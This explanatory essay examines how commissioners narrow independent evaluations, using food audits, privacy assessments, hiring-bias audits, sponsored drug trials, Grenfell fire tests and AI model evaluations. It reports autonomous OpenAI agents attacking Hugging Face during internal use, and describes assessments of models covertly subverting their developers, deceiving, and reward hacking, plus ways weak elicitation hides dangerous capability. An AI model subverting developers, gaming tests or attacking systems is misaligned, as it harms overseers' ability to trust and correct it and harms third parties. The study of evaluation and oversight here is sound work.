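Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it changes during training. According to Apollo Research, outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. OpenAI said in 2025 that by default it gave outside assessors models "intended to be public or production-ready", with deeper access where an evaluation needed it.

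This leaves out what a model does inside the company before release. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was working to become an embedded evaluator at the time. Its reasoning still seems sound, because a test that begins near the end of development cannot prevent an accident that happens earlier.

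OpenAI has given evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4. Further training can change a model's behaviour after the evaluator has finished, so a finding about an early checkpoint may not apply to the model the public uses.

### A compliance criterion in place of a safety question

On 25 July 2011, an auditor visited the packing shed of Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, and gave it 96% and a rating of "superior". The first known illness in an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, began six days later. Health officials traced the outbreak to Jensen's melons and counted 147 people who fell ill, 33 of whom died.

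The auditor worked for a subcontractor of PrimusLabs, a food-safety company that Jensen Farms had hired. According to a 2012 report by US House committee staff, he compared the shed with baseline industry practice and did not check whether it followed the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding guidance. Jensen had recently replaced its washing equipment with machinery previously used for potatoes, and had stopped putting disinfectant in the wash water. The auditor noted the lack of disinfectant on the first page of his report, but it hardly affected the score because the criteria did not require disinfectant.

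When FDA inspectors came in September, they found pools of water on the floor and equipment that was difficult to clean. Of the 39 swabs they took around the shed, 13 tested positive for listeria. Swabs in July might have found it too, although nobody knows how far it had spread by then. Checking whether the shed met the criteria did not require any swabs, but checking whether the melons could make someone ill probably would have.

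Two auditors who use the same written checklist should reach similar scores, and a grower knows in advance what to fix. But a percentage can make a checklist look like a measurement of risk. Jensen's 96% was its share of the available points, and the people who set the points had given little or no weight to the fault that mattered.

### Assumptions supplied by the commissioner

In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required it to run a privacy programme and to hire an outside assessor to report on the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC.

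PwC used a description of the privacy programme and its controls supplied by Facebook's management, and tested whether those controls were working. Its report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that they were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of users' privacy. In December 2015, during that period, Facebook had learned that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The published version of PwC's report does not mention the transfer, but it is redacted, so readers cannot tell whether the full version did.

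PwC may have answered its assigned question correctly. The researcher had collected most of the data before the period PwC assessed, and Facebook had since restricted what apps could collect. Facebook's controls could have worked as management described while an outsider still held millions of people's data. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that such assessments were not really audits, because they relied so heavily on the company's own assertions. The FTC seems to have accepted much of this criticism. When it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also required that the assessor's findings not rely primarily on management's assertions.

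Accepting a commissioner's statements without testing them differs from limiting an evaluation's scope. HireVue's customers could have found out which product ORCAA examined by reading the audit, but readers can mistake an untested statement for one of the evaluator's own findings.

### New York City's hiring audits

Lawmakers can narrow an evaluation as much as a commissioner can. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants. They must obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

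impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most often selected group

The law requires these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. Suppose a tool accepts half of the applicants under 50 and only a tenth of the older ones. If the men and women who apply have the same mix of ages, the impact ratio for women is 1, the best possible result, and the published summary does not show the age disparity.

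The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a very poor ratio complies by publishing it, but could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The city's rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem in one workplace. In an invented example, a large employer has 4,500 male and 4,500 female applicants, and the tool selects 40% of each. A small employer has 500 of each, and the tool selects 40% of the men and 10% of the women. The pooled selection rates are 40% for men and 37% for women, a ratio of about 0.93, compared with 0.25 at the small employer alone.

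The narrowest part of the law is its definition of the tools it covers. A tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The students could not tell whether an employer that posted nothing was breaking the law, had no such tool, or had decided that its tool did not count. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

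New York's State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement and reported the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases. Some of these may be lawful, because the auditors were also unsure who was covered. Still, a requirement is very hard for others to enforce when its scope depends on the employer's own judgement.

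### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas of work it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which turned these general aims into four specific scopes. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several of these scopes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Apollo and Transluce have published their own accounts.

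| Evaluator | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, in training, in tests and in internal use | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training runs | Aimed at debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and, under a preliminary agreement, OpenAI's monitoring | Other training runs, in the first phase |
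| Transluce | Selected tests that OpenAI uses to assess alignment in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour | Other safety tests; public results only for released models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. According to OpenAI, the team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims cover several stages of development but only one kind of hazard, subversion. A model that carelessly destroyed valuable data would not contradict any of them.

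By contrast, the first phase of METR's alignment assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, but leaves METR to set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, query checkpoints from the run and read records of the model's attempts at tasks. This is much more access than it had for the June evaluation of Sol, when it had no checkpoints from earlier in training. METR is now better placed to find a hazard that nobody listed, if the hazard occurs in this run.

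Transluce will spend its six weeks examining how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). It may study transcripts, safety documents and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. A finding that the tests are good will not mean that the models passed them or that OpenAI acted on the results.

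Goodfire's scope is the hardest to judge because OpenAI has named no safety claim for Goodfire to confirm or refute. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls it the vaguest of the four, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it will publish some of what it learns.

All four agreements concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of them covers, for instance, whether a released model would help a customer make a biological weapon. Other evaluators test for that, so the omission is not a fault in these agreements, but four favourable reports would not show that OpenAI's models are safe overall.

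### The pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, shortly after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Critics said that the November agreements fell well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes". She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

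Apollo's terms illustrate her point. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, reports that Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

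Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to interview more employees. ITPro quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent assessment of safety controls. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and approved of the choice of evaluators. But he noted that OpenAI had cited the Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, and he feared that the company was retreating from that promise.

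OpenAI's defenders could argue that deep access to one training run might reasonably count as employee-like, since most employees of a large company cannot see everything either. An engineer on one project may have no access to another project's code. The main difference is that employees learn things without asking. They overhear that a test keeps failing or read a worried message from another team, while an assessor with a fixed scope has to know what to request. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews with staff, who "tell you what you're missing". For hazards that nobody has listed, this kind of access may matter more than access to another model checkpoint.

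The critics have the better case on the narrow question of whether OpenAI had kept the promise by November. Transluce, one of OpenAI's own assessors, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. METR said in its October proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

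However, the promise had no deadline, and OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

### The case for narrow scopes

A precise question is more likely to get a reliable answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A single clear counterexample would refute a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". An evaluator asked "Is this company's AI safe?" has no obvious place to start or stop. The weakness of Apollo's approach is that a developer can decline to make a claim about an awkward subject. Apollo also starts from management's assertions, as PwC did, but it will test OpenAI's claims with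 its own experiments.

Concentration also helps when resources are limited. Suppose that an evaluator can afford 3,000 test runs and that a model has one dangerous behaviour, which appears in one run in 1,000 of the relevant test. If all the runs go to that test, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the evaluator divides the runs equally among ten possible hazards, the relevant test gets 300 of them and the chance falls to 26%.

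Those figures assume that the evaluator concentrated on the right hazard. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the real one, testing a single hazard finds it only 9.5% of the time, and spreading the runs across hazards is much better. Testing a single hazard is better only if the evaluator has more than a roughly 27% chance of picking the right one. The commissioner is often best able to pick it because it knows the product, but that knowledge would also let it choose a hazard it already knows to be absent. The value of a narrow scope therefore depends heavily on who chose it and why.

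A narrow scope can also be justified when few outsiders have the resources for a broader evaluation. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if someone trained it further for harmful purposes. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A broader commission might have produced a weaker copy of the experiment and less useful criticism. This account comes from OpenAI, but readers can at least judge its reasons for rejecting recommendations.

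Security is another reason to limit an evaluation's scope, because testing dangerous abilities can itself do damage. After security incidents during outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with testers, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a test must stop. Such limits are sensible when a model might attack a real computer, but they do not justify excluding a hazard that an evaluator could study from existing records in a secure room.

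Defenders of narrow scopes can add that the harm comes from readers mistaking a narrow result for a broad one. This explains much of what went wrong in several of the cases above. ORCAA's work on one hiring assessment became misleading when HireVue presented it as evidence about its assessments in general. A buyer who understood that Jensen's 96% was a score for industry practice would have had less reason to trust Jensen's melons.

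Reading the audit accurately would not have protected the workers at Rana Plaza. Loblaw had ordered a social audit and had no reason to think it was getting a structural one, but the retailers left the structure to local authorities that had failed to keep the building safe. After the collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, under which engineers inspected the structure, wiring and fire safety of about 1,100 factories. By October 2014 the engineers had found more than 80,000 safety problems. Many were less serious than a risk of collapse, but the engineers found the structure of more than a dozen buildings so weak that they called for work to stop.

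## Choice of test, comparison and outcome

Even when the terms of reference include a hazard, someone has to decide how to test for it. A drug trial, for example, needs a comparison treatment, a dose, a group of patients, an outcome to measure and a date to stop. Each of these choices can favour the commissioner without anyone falsifying data. The best evidence of this comes from medicine, where researchers have run thousands of similar trials with different funders and usually say who paid.

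### How an accurate trial can favour its sponsor

Suppose an existing drug helps 60% of patients, a new drug helps 50% and a placebo helps 30%. A company that tests its new drug against the placebo can truthfully report a benefit of 20 percentage points, but the drug would look 10 points worse if tested against the existing one. The company could also include the existing drug but give too little of it to work well, or so much that it causes unusual side effects. The choice of patients matters too, because young and otherwise healthy volunteers often tolerate a drug better than the people who will eventually take it.

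Some trials measure a surrogate outcome, which is quicker or easier to observe than the benefit patients want. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that are associated with sudden death. A publicly funded American trial then found that the drugs also increased deaths. By 1991 it had recorded 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

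The length of follow-up can matter just as much. In 2000, investigators in a trial sponsored by the maker of the painkiller celecoxib reported that the drug caused fewer serious stomach problems than older painkillers over six months. The trial had run longer, and most of the advantage disappeared in the full data. The investigators said the later results were unreliable because so many patients had dropped out after six months. The dropouts were a real problem, but the six-month cut-off still favoured the sponsor's drug.

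A sponsor can also measure many outcomes and emphasise the best one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any single outcome, and a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Most of these choices can have an innocent reason. Placebo trials often need fewer patients, and a surrogate outcome can shorten a trial by years. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, treats authors' conflicts of interest as context for judging the comparison treatment, the choice of patients and the risk of selective reporting. Researchers can rarely tell from one trial's design why the sponsor chose it, so they look for patterns across many trials.

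### The Cochrane review

The largest such comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017 through Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Lundh's team gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

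Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independently funded ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). These are relative differences, so if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers could be pooled on harmful effects, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

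The review also checked whether sponsored studies were less rigorous. The standard checks include whether researchers assigned patients to treatments unpredictably and how many patients dropped out. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), covered 13 studies that examined methods, and none of them rated industry research as poorer.

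This suggests that the bias mostly arises outside the part of a trial that the standard checks cover. A company can choose a weak comparison treatment and then run the trial impeccably, leave other well-run trials unpublished, or describe the results generously. In the Cochrane review, the conclusions of sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with their results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that the reviewers listed possible ways for bias to enter, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions, but their pooled figures cannot show how much each one contributed.

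Technical competence is therefore weak reassurance in commissioned evaluations generally. An expert who checks only whether the evaluator followed its protocol could approve every study in a biased collection.

### Whether companies simply back better products

A less troubling explanation for the Cochrane figures may be that companies fund the trials they expect to succeed. A late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, so they have good reason to be selective. If they are good at predicting success, sponsored trials will have better results even if nobody biases them. The Cochrane review cannot rule this out, because companies and independent funders may have been testing different products.

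*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials. Conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80% of the 106 trials with both industry and other funding. Siena and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily prove bias. Companies may pay the full cost of trials of their most promising products and share the cost of trials of riskier ones, which could produce this gap without any bias. The comparison also includes no trials free of industry money. Successful treatments probably attract more citations, so both percentages may be higher than for trials in general.

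The difference looks larger in nutrition. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, studied 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. The people who classified the conclusions did not know who had funded each article. Among studies that gave people a drink or one of its components and measured the response, none funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, while 37% of those with no industry funding did. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding as without it.

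That estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.27 to 45.73, and the separate comparison of drink experiments included only 35 studies. Lesser and colleagues couldn't compare the quality of the articles because they varied so much. They suggested that companies might fund only studies likely to make their own products look good or a competitor's look bad. Their data are compatible with either selective funding of this kind or biased research.

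A better test holds the products constant. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) does this with 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Some compared the same two drugs, or the same drug and a placebo, but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor worked better than its competitor Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

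Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. Because this figure comes from trials of the same pairs of treatments, it can't be explained by companies testing better drugs, as the innocent explanation predicts, or choosing weaker comparisons, though they tended to do both. Another study, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes a similar pattern in company-funded trials of antipsychotics, and it is hard to see how all three results in its title could be true.

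Selective publication explained most of the effect in Oostrom's data. Trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length and type of patient explained little, although she could test only the features that trials reported. So once a company had picked the two drugs to compare, its choice of which finished trials to publish seems to have mattered more than small changes to the design. (A later section covers the contracts that give sponsors this choice.) Funders were not assigned at random, and psychiatric drugs may be unusual because their trial results depend heavily on doctors' ratings of patients. Still, Oostrom's study is the strongest evidence here against the view that companies merely fund trials their drugs were already likely to win.

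### Evidence against a sponsorship effect

Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013), in *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or prebiotics. They found no significant link between funding and the trials' overall conclusions or most of the measured outcomes.

But only 11 of the trials had declared funding from outside industry. Seven of those 11 (64%) reached a positive overall conclusion, compared with 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%). The industry-funded rate is about 26% higher, which is close to the difference in the Cochrane review. With so few independent trials, a real difference of this size would usually fail to reach statistical significance. The review of these trials is therefore weak evidence against a sponsorship effect.

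Some of the trials' conclusions may also have been generous. Most outcomes showed no significant difference between the formulas, yet 73% of the trials had conclusions that favoured the product. Of the 37 industry-funded trials that measured weight gain, 14 had a positive conclusion about it, compared with none of the seven independently funded ones. This need not be spin, because parents mainly want to know that babies on a new formula grow normally, and a result of no difference can reassure them.

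Animal research is an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined tests of cholesterol-lowering drugs in animals and found smaller benefits in the industry-sponsored studies. This may be because a company about to spend millions on human trials has a strong interest in finding out early if a drug does not work. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

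The statin studies suggest that a test's purpose matters as well as who pays for it. The same commissioner may want an accurate answer when it is deciding what to do but a favourable one when it is trying to sell something.

### The fire tests behind Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible insulation and cladding. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold these materials. All three manufacturers it criticised could cite test results for their products.

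Celotex made most of the insulation. To sell it for tall buildings, the company commissioned a large-scale fire test from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a privatised government laboratory. For these tests, technicians build a section of wall more than eight metres high, light a fire at the bottom and record temperatures further up. Celotex's first test failed in early 2014. Its second passed that May, with fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards added to the wall in critical positions. BRE's report did not mention the boards, and the inquiry found that BRE had been complicit in this.

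Back-checks like those in Gujarat would not have helped here. A second team testing the same wall would presumably have recorded similar temperatures and confirmed the pass. The deception lay in what Celotex had built and what the report left out, so readers needed an accurate description of the wall more than a second set of measurements.

Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the Grenfell walls, relied on a 2005 test to present its insulation as suitable for tall buildings in general, although the test applied only to the particular wall that had passed. It also changed the product afterwards. Walls containing the newer version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan continued to sell it. The company has acknowledged serious failings in its UK insulation business but says the inquiry did not find that they caused the fire.

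Arconic made the cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a highly flammable plastic. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or fold them into trays called cassettes, which were used at Grenfell. By 2005 Arconic had test results showing that cassettes were far more dangerous in a fire than riveted panels. According to the inquiry, Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of the danger from the market, and the body that certified the panels for British buyers did not see the worst results. Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product or misled anyone.

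After the fire, the government commissioned its own large-scale tests. Walls with polyethylene-cored panels failed whether the insulation was foam or mineral wool, so the standard test could detect the hazard when used on the right combination of materials.

The Grenfell inquiry could demand internal documents, so it could establish what the companies knew when they made their choices. Researchers who compare published drug trials usually have to infer this. But the Grenfell evidence does not show how often manufacturers manipulate fire tests, and these companies went well beyond choosing a convenient comparison.

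### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and developers advertise their models' high rankings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let developers test several unreleased variants of a model at once, without having to disclose or release any of them. Meta tested 27 such variants on the main ranking and 16 more on a ranking for models that interpret images. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the same site, so they too had a stake in the result.

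The more scores vary by chance, the more a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and random differences in votes give each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, even if every vote is genuine.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer could submit more models, so it was not treating those that submitted fewer unfairly. It also said that publishing scores for models the public could not use made no sense. This defence has some merit, because if the variants really differ and the developer releases the one people like best, users get a better model. New votes on the released version would also gradually correct a score that was high by luck.

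For that to work, the developer has to release the model it tested. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 and advertised a score that put one version in second place on LMArena. As Meta's announcement said, this was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

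### Elicitation, baselines and thresholds

A developer wants a high score on a popularity ranking, but may prefer a low one on a test of whether its model can help with a cyberattack. It can get a low score by putting little effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show the most it can do.

The test set-up can change scores greatly. In April 2024, researchers at Meta tested several models on finding and exploiting software flaws and concluded that they were not yet good enough to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Two months later Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, published results on the same tests after giving models a debugger and other tools a human expert would use, more room to reason, and repeated attempts. The best score rose from 5% to 100% on one group of problems and from 24% to 76% on a harder group.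 Neither evaluation was commissioned, and there is no sign that Meta wanted low scores. But a commissioner that specified the simpler set-up could have obtained an honest report that no model scored above 5% on the first group.

Repeated attempts are appropriate here, even though picking the best of many variants distorts a leaderboard. One success in 20 attempts is enough for an attacker if the failures do no harm and the attacker can recognise the success. An evaluator that gives a model hints or tools that no plausible attacker would have may exaggerate the danger, so evaluators should state whose effort they are trying to match. Strong elicitation takes time, which many evaluators lack.

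The comparison group matters as much in these evaluations as it does in drug trials. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study, run with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, of whether GPT-4 helped people plan the creation of a biological threat. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students attempted the tasks, half of them using only the internet and half also using GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25.

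OpenAI reported that these differences were not statistically significant. Because it had measured several outcomes, it applied a stricter standard to each, which guards against the 64% problem described above. It acknowledged in a footnote that the biologists' improvement would have been significant if accuracy had been the only outcome. The stricter standard is good practice when a company claims that its drug works, because it makes false claims of success less likely, but in a test for danger it raises the chance of missing a real one. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figures that let critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus make this objection.

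The score of the comparison group also limits how bad a result can look. In a similar trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for people with only the internet and 63%, about 2.5 times as high, for those who also had the model. Because nobody can score above 100%, even a perfect model could have raised the average only fourfold, so no model could have reached a danger threshold set at a fivefold increase. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the danger.

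A developer might instead compare its new model with the models people already have. This usefully shows how much danger the release adds, but it can hide a gradual increase. If ten successive models each raise an amateur's chance of success by five percentage points, the chance could rise from 10% to 60% while every report describes a small change.

The effect of all these choices depends on the threshold. Suppose a developer considered a model dangerous once its 50% time horizon reached 40 hours, about one working week. METR's usual scoring rule put Sol below that threshold, at 11.3 hours, but its two alternative rules both put Sol above it. If the threshold were 10 hours, Sol would exceed it under all three rules. A developer that chooses the threshold or the scoring rule after seeing the results can therefore often decide whether the model is judged dangerous.

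## Who holds the data and what the evaluator may see

A developer might give an evaluator 200 transcripts of its AI agents at work, none of them alarming. The agents may be well behaved, or the developer may hold 10,000 transcripts and have handed over 200 reassuring ones. The evaluator can confirm that every transcript is genuine and still not know which is true, because that check does not reveal how many others exist. The selection may also be unintentional, since an employee who searches an archive for certain keywords will miss records that use other words.

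An evaluator can test for missing records if it has a second list that the commissioner did not use to compile the first. Financial auditors do this when they pick payments from a bank statement and look for the matching invoices. If a file lacks 10% of the relevant records and the evaluator looks for 30 picked at random from the second list, the chance that all 30 turn up is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

A full match is therefore good evidence that the file is nearly complete, but only if the evaluator picks the 30.

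An evaluator can also reduce its dependence on the commissioner by asking for raw records, automatic software logs and staff interviews. With raw records, the evaluator does not have to trust someone else's summaries or labels. Automatic logs are harder to edit afterwards than reports, and may show that someone deleted something. Staff interviews can reveal records that the evaluator would not otherwise know to ask for. The commissioner can still refuse any of these requests, but it is harder to give a selective answer to an evaluator who knows what is missing.

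### Full data from two drug companies

In 2001 a psychiatric journal published Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with depression. The drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK), paid for the trial. The article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective".

Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015), using the company's full internal report and, for about a third of the patients, the forms on which doctors had recorded events during treatment. They found that paroxetine had worked no better than a placebo. They also counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour among the 93 who took paroxetine, while the original article had reported five. Part of the problem was that the company had classified some suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", and nobody could tell from the published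 tables what that term covered.

The original authors rejected the charge of misreporting and said they had followed good practice. GSK let the reanalysts see the forms only through a remote computer system, which made the work so slow that they checked only a third of the forms.

Governments bought large stocks of the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in the 2000s, partly because they expected it to prevent serious complications. Britain spent £424 million. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 article that pooled ten trials sponsored by the manufacturer, Roche, and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by more than half. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals. An early Cochrane review relied on the pooled figures until a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out in 2009 that nobody outside the company could check the other eight trials.

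The Cochrane team spent about four years trying to get the full reports of oseltamivir trials from Roche. The team's 2014 review used the reports of 20 trials and found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting. It found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions.

This did not end the argument. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, funded by Roche through a foundation, analysed data on individual patients and again found fewer hospital admissions. They focused on patients with confirmed influenza, whereas the Cochrane team had counted everyone treated because it suspected that the drug interfered with the test used to confirm infection. With the full data, outsiders could now see that the disagreement came from the choice of which patients to count.

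### Second Sight and the Post Office

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran it. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

In 2012, under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to look into sub-postmasters' complaints. Under the agreed terms, Second Sight could request any relevant information, and the Post Office would provide what it had. In an interim report in July 2013, the firm described two software faults that had affected 76 branches but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office emphasized the second finding.

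Access became harder as the work went on. In February 2015 Ian Henderson of Second Sight told a parliamentary committee that the firm still lacked full prosecution files and some emails it had requested long before. The emails concerned a Fujitsu office where, according to one sub-postmaster, staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office maintained that it was providing what it had agreed to. Five weeks after the hearing, it gave Second Sight notice that its contract would end. The firm's last report, completed that April, criticised the Post Office for taking legal action without first finding out what had caused the shortfalls.

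In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In July 2013, a week after the interim report, a barrister had advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in prosecutions without disclosing faults he knew about. The Post Office did not show Second Sight this advice, which came to light in 2020.

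Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry that followed, concluded in the first volume of its report (July 2025) that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. He wrote that the Post Office had nonetheless "maintained the fiction" that the system's data was always accurate.

Second Sight had a written promise of access but no way to enforce it against a commissioner that could end the contract. Even its limited access was useful, because the faults described in the interim report prompted the barrister to ask what the engineer had known. But the finding of "no evidence so far" meant very little while the Post Office and Fujitsu held so much of the evidence.

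### Levels of access to AI models

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI evaluator's access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds the ability to train the model further and limited information about what happens inside it. White-box access exposes the model's internal calculations in full.

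The information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and safeguards. The paper combines the dimensions into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
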